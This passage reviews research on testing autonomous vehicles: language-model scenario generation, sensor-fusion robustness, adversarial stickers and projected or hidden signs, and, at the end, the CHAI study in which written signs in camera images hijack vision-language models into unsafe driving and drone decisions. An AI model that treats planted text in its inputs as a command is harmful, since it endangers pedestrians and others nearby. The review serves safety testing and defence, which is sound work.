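Challenger also checks that each scene is solvable. It keeps a scene only if the vehicle under test could drive safely along the path it took in the original recording, so at least one safe path is known to exist. However, the whole evaluation is open-loop. It only checks whether the path each system proposes for the next three seconds hits anything, so some of these collisions might not have happened in a closed-loop run.

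### Language models that write scenarios

All these programs start from a situation that somebody has already chosen. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues used a language model to make that choice. Their system, ScenGE, takes a description of a harmless situation, such as a car driving around a corner, and looks up related material in a small library of 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation. The language model then proposes a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. It specifies the adversary's type, position and behaviour, the type of road and the state of the traffic light.

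ScenGE inserts these details into a template written in Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes. A Scenic program can specify ranges and relations, such as a pedestrian somewhere behind the truck, instead of fixed values. It is therefore an executable logical scenario, from which the software draws a concrete scenario for each run. The template also limits the damage from a bad suggestion, because the language model only fills in slots.

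In the second stage, ScenGE adds ten background vehicles to the scene, records how they move and selects the four whose movements are most relevant to the car and the adversary. It then adjusts their paths to bring them closer to the car and block its view of the adversary, while keeping their motion smooth. In the truck example, one vehicle occupies the next lane while another hides the pedestrian.

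Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenarios with ScenGE and 800 with each of five other methods, using the same eight situations as SafeBench. They tested three driving systems trained by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| ScenGE | 82.0% |
| ChatScene, which also uses a language model | 75.1% |
| CARLA's scenario generator (parameter sweep) | 49.3% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% |
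| AdvSim | 41.7% |
| Learning-to-Collide | 40.1% |

The paper's headline increase of 31.96% is the gap in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the five baselines. ScenGE beat the best baseline by about 7 points, and ChatScene did slightly better than ScenGE in two of the eight situations. The large gap in the table is between the methods that use a language model and those that don't. ScenGE's second stage seems to add less. When the researchers adjusted six vehicles instead of four, the collision rate fell to 78.1%, perhaps because the drivers became more cautious when the traffic was obviously chaotic.

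ScenGE found more crashes but not more traffic violations. The cars ran red lights less often than in the scenarios of the four older methods, and stop signs less often than with any baseline. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their design, which concentrates on interactions between vehicles. The cars also completed only 47% of their routes on average, so crashes may have stopped them before they reached more lights and signs. Either way, a search that rewards near misses is poorly suited to testing whether a car obeys the right signal.

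The three drivers were also fairly weak. LMDrive, which is built around a language model with camera and lidar input, lost much less performance. Its driving score fell from 87.7 in ordinary traffic to 83.7 with a single adversary and 80.4 with the full scenario. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to treat 82% as a modern system's crash rate.

Retraining gave better results. The researchers trained one driver on scenarios from eight of the ten routes in each situation and tested it on the other two. It crashed in 3.1% of the test scenes, compared with 4.3% after training on ChatScene's scenarios and 13.5% to 21.6% after training on the other methods' scenarios. The test routes were new but covered the same eight situations as the training routes, so the driver may have become safer only in those situations.

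Liu and colleagues then staged two of the threats on a closed road, using a real automated vehicle whose identity they withheld for commercial reasons. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from a hidden position, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 tests. In the other, a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle as it turned left, and the vehicle failed to change its path in 9 of 15. These failures occurred even though the team had limited the speed for safety.

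The road test shows that a threat from the generator can make a physical car fail, which many papers on simulated search never try to show, but it supports little else. With only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the pedestrian failure rate is about 45% to 92%. The paper reports no runs in which the pedestrian stepped out in plain view, so it is unclear how much hiding the pedestrian contributed to the failures. Hidden pedestrians are also a well-known hazard that a test engineer could have proposed without a language model.

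To check plausibility, the researchers showed simulated videos to 30 licensed drivers, who rated them 4.8 out of 5 for realism and 4.9 for danger. The drivers did not rate ordinary scenes or scenes from rival methods for comparison, so the high scores are weak evidence that such traffic occurs. The paper also claims that the scenarios transfer to MetaDrive, another simulator, but gives no figures. Some of the crashes may therefore depend on how CARLA models braking or visibility. A simple precaution would be to rerun each failure in a second simulator and treat those that disappear as suspect.

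### Crashes that a better driver could avoid

ScenGE's optimisation does not require crashes to be avoidable. Liu and colleagues describe their main example as one in which the surrounding vehicles prevent the car from taking safe evasive action. If the car had no safe option at any point in the run, we learn nothing about the driver from the crash. The retraining result is somewhat reassuring, because a driver that crashes in only 3% of new scenes must be avoiding most of the threats. But this holds only if the new scenes were as hard as the original ones, and it doesn't identify which of the original crashes were unavoidable.

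Li and colleagues calculate the boundary between what a car can and can't do safely, and place the tests on it. Suppose a car waiting at a junction has to travel 20 m to clear it. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs √(2 × 20/2) ≈ 4.5 seconds. Another car approaching on the crossing road at 50 km/h covers 62 m in that time. If that car is 55 m away, the waiting car must stay where it is. If it is 75 m away, the waiting car can go with a little time to spare. Tests just on either side of 62 m are informative, whereas random positions up to 300 m would mostly be easy. The waiting car can always stay where it is in this example, so any crash is the autopilot's fault.

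The researchers worked out such critical configurations for an open road, a merge and a crossing. Each involves the vehicle under test, an arriving vehicle whose route may intersect its own, and a vehicle ahead beyond the conflict point. They applied the method to Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots supplied with CARLA and LGSVL. The accidents happened mainly because the autopilots overestimated what the car could do when they switched from approaching carefully to crossing. Other defects made cars so cautious that they could hold up traffic.

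The method needs far fewer tests because it assumes that an autopilot which passes the most critical case will also pass easier ones. This is plausible for gaps in traffic, since a car that correctly judges a 63 m gap should manage one of 100 m. The assumption is much harder to defend for perception, where a car may recognise an officer at 60 m but miss the same officer at 40 m because a billboard is now in the background. Contradictory cues have no obvious order from easy to hard, so a tester can't infer the results of other cases from a few critical ones.

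### What a search over contradictions would need

| Method | What it changes | How it finds failures | Check that a safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Positions and paths of other road users | Mainly collisions | None in the selection rule |
| TrashFuzz | Roadside objects | Distance to a rule violation | No explicit check, but objects must not block the road |
| Challenger | Path of one other vehicle | Close approaches | The recorded path stays clear |
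| ScenGE | An adversary and four nearby vehicles | Closeness and blocked views | None in the optimisation |
| Critical configurations | Positions and speeds of vehicles | Calculated limits | Built into every test |

Nearly all of these searches change how road users move and leave the signs, signals, map and sensors accurate. TrashFuzz comes nearest to a contradiction, since Apollo identifies a red light as green. But the scene itself is consistent, and a person standing there would see one red light and some bins. SafeBench's separate tests change the colour, shape and angle of objects to cause detection errors, but the camera and lidar still observe the same altered object.

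To extend a search to contradictions, a tester first needs to add new variables. In the officer's case, these would include the colour of the lamp, the officer's gesture, when the gesture begins and which way the officer faces. Some variables are easy to add. For example, a tester can create a conflict with the map by putting cones across a simulated lane and leaving the stored map unchanged. ScenGE's language model could already generate a scenario in which an officer beckons cars through a red light, but the later stage would still adjust only the traffic around the officer, and the evaluation would still count crashes.

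The failure score has to follow the order of precedence. If a rule forbids the car from ever crossing the line on red, the score drops below zero when the car correctly obeys an officer who beckons it through. The search then records a failure and looks for more scenes like it. The rule needs an exception for officers. The tester also needs to require the car to act, for example by moving off within ten seconds of a clear signal to go, because otherwise a car that stayed stopped out of caution would still pass.

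The solvability check should also change. Challenger checks whether a safe path existed, which is enough when the threat is another car in view. If a van hides the officer until the car is 20 m from the line, the scenario still passes this check because the car could have braked at 60 m, but no driver would have had a reason to brake that early. The stopping-distance constraint should therefore start when the cue that determines the correct action becomes visible.

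Realism is harder to achieve, because its usual sources tend to exclude the scenes the search is meant to find. A traffic model trained on recorded driving will contain few officers, if any, and may treat a scene with one as implausible. Song and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of generative models in driving tests and list poor generalisation to underrepresented data as a common limitation. Written rules such as TrashFuzz's placement guidelines look more promising, since manuals specify where a temporary sign may stand and how a flagger holds a paddle. But they don't cover what happens when a crew ignores the manual, which is often what creates the conflict.

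A simulator normally generates the camera image and the lidar points from one model of the world, so the two agree unless the tester makes them conflict. The tester can alter one sensor's output directly, which is simple but may produce errors that no real sensor makes. The tester can instead model the physical cause of a conflict, such as glare in a lens or a flat picture on the back of a van, but this requires knowing how real sensors respond to that cause.

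## Experiments in which sensors disagree

To study sensor disagreement, researchers often take recordings from real cars, damage or falsify one sensor's data, and measure how much worse the software then detects objects. Few experiments use a full driving simulator. How much detection worsens depends heavily on the stage at which the software combines the sensors' data.

### Early, middle and late fusion

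Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish three fusion designs. Early fusion joins the sensors' raw or lightly processed data before one network processes it. In middle fusion, separate networks turn each sensor's data into features (numerical descriptions of the scene), which the system then merges. Late fusion keeps the sensors' data apart until near the output, and often combines lists of detected objects.

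If a pedestrian appears in the camera data but not in the lidar data, an early-fusion system doesn't expose the disagreement, because it has no separate output for each sensor. In a middle-fusion system, the outcome depends on how much influence each sensor's features gained in training. Some camera-radar detectors favor the camera by design, keeping only the radar points that match candidate objects found in the camera image. This removes false radar points, but also real ones, such as a point from a stalled car that the camera missed.

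Late fusion exposes the disagreement, so a designer has to write a rule for it. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps any object that only lidar or radar reports and labels it with its source. An object that appears only as a box in the camera image gets no position in the scene unless another component supplies one. This is right for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van, but the system treats a real pedestrian whom the lidar missed the same way.

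### When to brake for an obstacle that one sensor reports

A designer could instead calculate how likely the obstacle is. Suppose an obstacle is present at 1% of the places where the car has to decide. The camera detects 95% of obstacles and gives a false alarm at 2% of empty places. The lidar misses 5% of obstacles and gives a false alarm at 1% of empty places. (All these numbers are assumed.) If the camera reports an obstacle, the lidar reports none and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

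P(obstacle) = (0.01 × 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 2.4%.

If fog raises the lidar's miss rate to 50%, its failure to report anything is much weaker evidence, and the probability rises to about 19.5%.

Suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking is right when 100p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. The car should therefore brake in both clear air and fog, even though it will make about 41 needless stops for each real obstacle in clear air and about four in fog. If hard braking also risks a crash from behind, so that a collision is only 30 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold rises to 3.2% and the car should brake only in fog.

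A planner can also slow the vehicle and wait for another frame, but that frame may add little information. If errors were independent between frames, seeing the same disagreement again would raise the clear-air probability from 2.4% to 5.5%. But a picture on a van can cause the same false detection in every frame.

Errors can also be correlated between sensors. If they were independent, 0.25% of obstacles would escape both sensors. Suppose 3% do, perhaps because heavy snow affects both. The lidar still misses 5% in total, so the share of obstacles that only the camera reports falls from 4.75% to 2%. The probability in the clear-air example falls to 1.0%, almost exactly the braking threshold.

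Deception changes the probability of an obstacle far more. If an attacker can always hide an obstacle from the lidar, the lack of a lidar detection is no evidence against an obstacle, and the probability is 33%. If the attacker can always make the camera report an obstacle, the probability is 0.05%. The sensor outputs are the same in both cases, so choosing between these figures requires evidence about the attack.

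Recorded driving can supply better miss rates for the accidental cases. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs separate camera and lidar detectors over the same scenes and labels roughly 400,000 objects, across three sets of sensors, by which sensors detected them. The causes of disagreement change with distance, and which sensor detects an object depends more on its physical cross-section than on its distance. A single miss rate of 5% is therefore too crude. The calculation also needs false-alarm rates, which labels on real objects don't provide.

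### The camera-radar study

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when either the camera or the radar is wrong. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, and altered the data from one sensor at a time. The eight camera perturbations were three types of blur that imitate a dirty lens, four types of motion blur (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational), and the distortion from an extra lens placed in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations changed the measured distances, added false points or deleted real ones. The researchers applied each perturbation at three strengths.

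The study tested five fusion systems on two tasks. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate how far away each part of the image is. DORN uses late fusion and the others use middle fusion. The study doesn't cover early-fusion models because they had no public code.

The table shows how much performance at the strongest setting differs from undisturbed performance. Detection is measured by mean average precision, a score for finding and placing objects, and depth by average error. Worse performance therefore appears as a fall for detection and a rise for depth.

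| System | Task | Vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 50% false radar points added | 70% of radar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection | −25% | −4% | −2% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection | −25% | −8% | −7% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | Depth | +175% (+116% in a second set of results) | +21% | +2% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth | +412% | +13% | +2% | +3% |
| DORN | Depth | +333% | +17% | +1% | +2% |

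Even the weakest vertical blur reduced detection by 20% in RADIANT and 14% in CRN. The 251% increase in depth error highlighted in the study at that strength is for Cam&mmWave alone. The error rose by 104% in DORN and by 37% or 48% in RC-PDA, depending on the set of results.

The detection losses may be larger than they appear. Under seven of the eight camera perturbations, RADIANT's score fell from 0.363 to about 0.27 and then stopped falling, even when the perturbation was made stronger. Zhou and colleagues altered images from only the front camera, one of six on a nuScenes car. The remaining 0.27 may come largely from the other five cameras, in which case the perturbations removed most of the front camera's contribution.

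The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the systems' design: camera images are dense, radar points are sparse, and the software filters the radar points and gives low weight to doubtful ones. The small losses in performance when radar was corrupted are therefore weak evidence that these systems handle conflict well. False radar points did little harm mostly because radar had little influence, which is also why correct radar data did little to help when the camera failed. The strengths of the camera and radar corruptions are also hard to compare, since nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to deleting 70% of the radar points.

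The study used untargeted attacks to lower average performance, not to create one convincing false car in the lane. A single false car could make a planner brake hard while barely changing an average taken over thousands of objects.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems check while driving whether the two sensors' distance estimates differ by more than their uncertainties allow. A large gap shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. To identify the faulty sensor, the system could predict the current scene from earlier frames and discount the sensor that departs from the prediction. The researchers haven't tested this idea, and it would have trouble with a pedestrian who steps out suddenly, because the correct sensor would then be the one that departs from the prediction.

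### Degraded sensors and convincing false readings

A blurred camera image contains less information, and the blur is a sign that something is wrong. A sensor can also supply clean, plausible data that are wrong, as with the picture on the van, where nothing in the image reveals the error.

Most benchmarks test degraded sensors. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two early ones: RoboBEV, which tests systems that build a bird's-eye view of the road, and Robo3D, which tests lidar software under corruption and sensor failure. Robo3D cannot measure how a system handles disagreement between camera and lidar, because the software it tests uses only lidar. MultiCorrupt then applied ten kinds of degradation to systems that combine camera and lidar.

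In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) ran the camera-lidar detector Focals Conv-F on KITTI-C, which has 20 types of corruption at five severities. The detector's score for cars was 85.9 on clean data and 85.8 with crosstalk in the lidar, but 45.1 in fog, 42.0 in rain and 34.6 in snow. Adding small networks that correct each sensor's features before fusion raised the snow score to 54.7. The bad weather here tests degradation, and it often affects both sensors at once, which *MambaFusion* (2026) gives as the reason its own fusion method gained little in snow.

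Two sensor faults together can reduce accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. Hao and colleagues created 13 corruptions for systems that draw lane lines and road edges from sensor data, and measured how much of its accuracy each system kept. One system, MapTR, kept 79% when a camera failed and 85% with lidar crosstalk. With both faults it kept 58%, compared with the 67% predicted by multiplying those two figures.

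Misalignment comes closer to a true contradiction. Both sensors deliver clean data, but an error in calibration or timing makes the same car appear in two places. Essl, Moscati and colleagues tested this with the MultiCorrupt benchmark in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026). The detection score of BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar system, fell from 0.70 to 0.42 under the worst spatial misalignment and to 0.47 under the worst timing error.

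Training a system to handle a missing sensor does not necessarily help it when sensors disagree. Hao and colleagues added a new fusion module to MapTR, altered its training data and sometimes dropped one sensor's features during training. The share of its accuracy that MapTR kept after a camera failure rose from 79% to 93%, but the share it kept under spatial misalignment fell from 69% to 63%. With the feature dropping alone, the share kept under misalignment fell to 57%. The average over all 13 corruptions rose from 70% to 79%, so a benchmark that reported only this average would not show the loss.

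### Closed-loop driving with a damaged sensor

Detection scores don't show whether the car would crash. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore drove 36 routes in the CARLA simulator with a damaged camera, a damaged lidar or both. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions.

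| System | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Fusion with fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser, which learns how to combine the sensors | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| The researchers' method, which estimates reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

When both sensors were weighted equally, adding a working lidar to a damaged camera did not improve the driving. The score was 3.7 points lower than with the damaged camera alone, but this gap is smaller than the spread of about 6 points in each result. The researchers' method instead estimates how unreliable each region of each sensor's data is and gives the unreliable regions less weight, so mud on part of the lens should not make the system discard the rest of the image.

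This is another test of degradation. Tao and colleagues trained the reliability estimates on artificial damage whose location they knew, so the method may not respond to an undamaged image of a false object. One result suggests this limit. The estimated unreliability rose to 37.5 times its normal level when the camera image disappeared entirely, but to only 1.1 times when the colours were wrong. However, the colour change was mild, and they did not measure whether it affected the driving.

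### Physical interference with cameras

Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, started from 300 images that an earlier team had collected by exposing a working camera to electromagnetic interference. Lost rows of data had left coloured strips across the images, from about three per image under mild interference to 15 under severe.

Liao and colleagues reproduced the strips in software and found no statistically significant difference between how much the real and simulated images degraded the performance of a range of object detectors. This supports the simulation but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, since a comparison using a small set of detectors could miss a moderate difference. The original photographs were also taken by showing general images to a camera, not by recording scenes from a moving car.

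The team then added strips to road images from a set of 10,000. On highways, the YOLOP model's detection score fell from 0.74 without interference to 0.58 under mild interference and 0.21 under severe interference. Its score for marking the area where a car can drive fell much less, from 0.92 to 0.80. This combination is dangerous because the software still finds the road but misses most of the vehicles on it.

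The strips visibly degrade the image, and a working lidar could in principle reveal the missing vehicles. Other physical attacks produce false but plausible readings. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a laser aimed at a camera changed the apparent colour of a traffic light. Lidar and radar can't contradict that reading, because neither measures the colour of a light. Altered signs create the same problem without interfering with the sensor.

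### How often systems reconcile conflicting detections

The corruption benchmarks measure accuracy after a disturbance but not whether the system noticed and resolved a conflict. Liu, Shi and colleagues define a conflict resolution rate to measure this. A conflict exists when at least two sources detect the same real object but disagree on an important attribute, such as its class or heading. The system resolves the conflict if its final output contains one matching object with the correct attributes.

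On nuScenes scenes, the researchers' system resolved 91.7% of such conflicts. Simply pooling the detections resolved none, and four methods that gave the pooled detections to a language model resolved 1.7% to 4.1%. Those four methods also reported 0.9 to 1.6 nonexistent objects per scene, compared with 0.1 for the researchers' system.

The wide gap reflects the weak baselines more than the difficulty of the problem. Pooling keeps every contradictory report, so it can only score zero. The language-model methods were the researchers' approximations of published systems and were not trained for the task. A fairer comparison would include a camera-lidar detector such as BEVFusion, which the researchers tested for accuracy but not for conflict resolution.

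The measure also leaves out the case in the braking example, where only one sensor reports an object and there is no second report to conflict with it. The study counts objects that its main detector missed, and its system recovered 74.6% of them. But about 13% of the objects in the system's final output matched nothing real, and the study does not report how many of those came from a single sensor.

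Two parts of the method matter for contradictory inputs, and the first handles correlated sources. BEVFusion already uses camera and lidar data, so treating its output as independent of the lidar would count the lidar data twice. If both estimate a car's position with a standard deviation of 2 m, the formula for independent estimates gives a combined standard deviation of 1.4 m. The method instead uses covariance intersection, a conservative rule for sources with shared errors, which keeps the standard deviation at 2 m when the two estimates have equal weight.

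The other part reduces the influence of any source that departs from the current estimate of an object. The initial position estimate comes from matching lidar with BEVFusion, which also depends on lidar. The rule should work when a minor source makes an ordinary error, but if the lidar is deceived, the rule could reduce the influence of a correct sensor. Liu and colleagues tested only naturally occurring detection errors, so the 91.7% does not cover deliberate deception.

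### More sensors or cameras only

Some developers, most prominently Tesla, argue that a car can drive with cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, roads are designed for human eyes, and a car without lidar or radar never has to resolve conflicts between their readings and the camera's. Others argue that a second type of sensor catches the first one's mistakes.

Under the numbers assumed in the braking example, a car with only a camera misses 5% of obstacles and stops needlessly at 2% of empty places. If it also has lidar and brakes whenever either sensor reports something, it misses 0.25% of obstacles and stops needlessly at 3% of empty places. But if 3% of obstacles escape both sensors, adding lidar reduces the misses only from 5% to 3%.

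Liu and colleagues' detection results give some support to the camera-only position. On nuScenes, a camera-only detector scored 64.8, a lidar-only detector 60.3 and the best fusion system 71.7. On a Waymo dataset, the camera-only detector was within 0.3 points of the best fusion systems. When the researchers pooled several detectors on nuScenes without reconciling them, the score was 58.0, lower than for either sensor alone. Tao and colleagues' equal-weight result also suggests that a badly combined second sensor can fail to improve results or make them worse.

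These detectors differ in much more than their sensors, though, so a comparison within one design is more informative. In the map-drawing results that Hao and colleagues list, a network called HIMap did better with fusion, scoring 74.3 with cameras and lidar together, 65.5 with cameras alone and 64.3 with lidar alone.

Adding a sensor does not by itself provide a backup. In the tests by Essl and colleagues, BEVFusion scored 0.67 with both sensors, 0.56 without the cameras and 0.01 with all six cameras working but no lidar. The camera-radar systems depended more on their cameras. UniBEV, another camera-lidar system, still scored 0.35 without lidar, so BEVFusion's collapse came from its design, not from the loss of lidar alone. Before counting a second sensor as protection, a tester should switch off each sensor in turn and check that the car can still drive.

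The camera-only argument is weakest on error detection. Without lidar, the car in the braking example has no conflicting readings to resolve, but its camera still misses one obstacle in 20, and it lacks the lidar reading that would have exposed most of those misses. Comparing overlapping cameras and successive frames can provide some of that check, but it helps less in fog or against a convincing picture, which can affect every camera in the same way. A well-designed second sensor therefore seems worth its extra false alarms, but this evidence comes from datasets and simulation. None of these studies compares crashes between otherwise similar cars with and without lidar.

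## Experiments with altered and misleading signs

Lidar and radar can't read the message on a road sign, so an altered sign can mislead a car whose sensors all work properly. Researchers first tested this on photographs, and later on production cars and on vision-language models that read text in the scene.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known experiment is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They altered a real stop sign with stickers that resembled graffiti in one version and abstract art in another. They photographed each version from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A neural network trained on 17 common American signs classified the photographs. An attack succeeded if the network classified the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign but classified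 an unaltered stop sign correctly from the same position.

The abstract-art stickers succeeded from all 15 positions and the graffiti from ten. The researchers also filmed the abstract-art sign from a moving car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph. The network misread the sign as a speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second network, trained mainly on German signs, did so in 87.5%.

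These results show that a classifier can misread a sign from many viewpoints, but not that a car would drive through the junction. Most of the photographs were taken too close to the sign to matter, because a car at 20 mph needs about 14 m to stop with firm braking and should already be slowing down by 12 m. The film covers greater distances, but a single percentage for the whole approach doesn't show whether the correct readings came early enough for the car to stop.

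The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less precisely, the share of images classified as the intended speed limit fell to 70% for the first network and 60% for the second, although both still misread the sign in at least 90% of cases. In a car, a detector has to find the sign in a full street scene before it can be classified. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), is cited in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) as evidence that the best detectors of the time resisted these stickers. Eykholt's team then reported that an improved version did fool one detector, YOLO.

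The attack also relied on full knowledge of the network, which an outsider would not normally have for a production car. The experiment did not include a planner, map or brakes.

Distance is still a weak point in newer work. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper and found that the attacks succeeded less often as the camera moved away. A 21 cm print at 5 m looks about as large to a camera as a 76 cm stop sign at 18 m, so distances measured with small prints don't apply directly to the road.

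### Published attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, reports the broadest test of whether such attacks work on other cars.

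The researchers borrowed or rented four cars that recognise signs and display them to the driver. They list five candidates (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they used or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gives five pairings of car and sign.

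The team recreated three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the camera and made two versions of each using different stand-in networks, which gave 30 combinations. On sunny afternoons, they drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar network.

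Results for individual combinations are less certain than the total. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The low speed may also have favoured the cars. Covering 50 m takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cameras had far more chances to recognise each sign than they would on a street. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car the five brands sold, although the team tested just one model from each of four of them.

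The study tested cars with driver-assistance systems and measured what the cars displayed, not how they moved. None of the runs shows a car driving itself through a stop sign.

### Remembering a sign after it disappears

To find out why the attacks did so poorly, Wang and colleagues placed a genuine sign in front of each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for three seconds at most. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, never kept one in memory.

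Memory makes a sign harder to hide and a fake one easier to plant. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and suppose an attack works in each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. To hide a genuine sign, the attack has to work in every stretch. To plant a fake, it has to work in only one:

P(sign stays hidden) = xᵐ, P(fake sign registers) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

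With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign registers 97% of the time. A test that averaged over the frames would give 50% for both.

The researchers applied this correction to measurements of the published attacks on the networks they were designed for. Average success at hiding a stop sign fell from 57% to 7% for one attack, from 87% to 45% for the second and from 48% to 5% for the third. The second attack also has a version that creates a fake sign. This version had looked much weaker than the hiding version when judged frame by frame, but after the correction it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 45% for hiding. On networks they were not designed for, the fake-sign version succeeded 64% of the time and the hiding version 12%.

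The correction probably overstates the effect, because the results for the stretches aren't independent. A sticker that fools a camera at 20 m is likely to fool it at 15 m too. If the attack always worked in all five stretches or in none, both probabilities would stay at 50%.

Memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the two successful attacks were against a car that remembers signs. Differences between the cars' recognition software probably matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the prediction that such signs would work well rests on the calculation and on the cars' response to genuine signs.

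A car's memory of signs could cause problems even without an attacker. A flagger's paddle has STOP on one side, and the flagger may turn it around while the car waits. A car that keeps the stop sign in memory until it has passed the spot would then be storing an instruction that no longer applies. The study didn't include this case, but a tester could stage it with a genuine paddle.

### Projected signs and signs in advertisements

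A fake sign doesn't have to stay in place if a car can memorise it in one second. In an earlier experiment, *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019), a drone carrying a projector showed false traffic signs to Mobileye, a camera-based driver-assistance device, which classified them as real. The researchers varied the colour, shape, size and duration of the projected sign, and the light around it.

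*bAdvertisement* (2022) applied the idea to print by embedding false signs in advertisements on buses or billboards, designed to be detected by a driver-assistance camera but missed by drivers. A person who did notice such a sign could dismiss it from context, since a speed limit in a perfume advertisement doesn't apply to the road, but a system that classifies only the patch of image containing the sign lacks that context. Both experiments concern driver assistance, and neither shows how a robotaxi with a detailed map would respond.

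### Written commands in the scene

A conventional sign recogniser matches what it detects to a fixed list of signs. A vision-language model can read any text in view, which may help at roadworks but also lets a stranger show the model written instructions. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models treat that text as a command. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

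In the driving task, a car waits at a crosswalk while pedestrians cross, and someone holds up a sign telling it to go. The car should stay stopped no matter who holds the sign, because even a police officer's signal wouldn't justify driving into people. The correct action is therefore clearer than in most conflicts between a person's directions and a traffic signal.

The researchers used DriveLM, a research agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action such as braking or turning left. The images came from nuScenes. Two other tasks involved drones. In one, the model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, with a misleading sign on the crowded roof. In the other, it had to identify a police car, and the misleading text was on a civilian car.

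The researchers ran each task on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. A search program, which could query the model but had no access to its internals, used one set of images to choose the wording and appearance of the signs. The researchers then tested the signs on new images and counted a success whenever the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

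They also tried printed signs in tests with a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another robot. The sign was either on that robot or beside it, and the attacker wanted the model to answer that the car should proceed.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, new images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing, new images | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
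| Finding a police car, new images | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without a sign matter because these models sometimes make the wrong choice even without one. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving tests without a sign. Adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, and the rates with and without it each have a spread of about 15 points, so that result is weak. For GPT-4o, the sign added about 80 points in both the driving test and the robotic-car test.

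Burbano and colleagues compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that composes misleading text for one particular image. On the images used in the search, SceneTAP redirected GPT-4o's drone landing in 6% of cases, while CHAI did so in 73%. The gap was much smaller for the police car, where SceneTAP succeeded in 77% of cases and CHAI in 92%. The tenfold improvement that the paper highlights therefore comes from a single task. SceneTAP has no results on new images because it makes a separate sign for each image.

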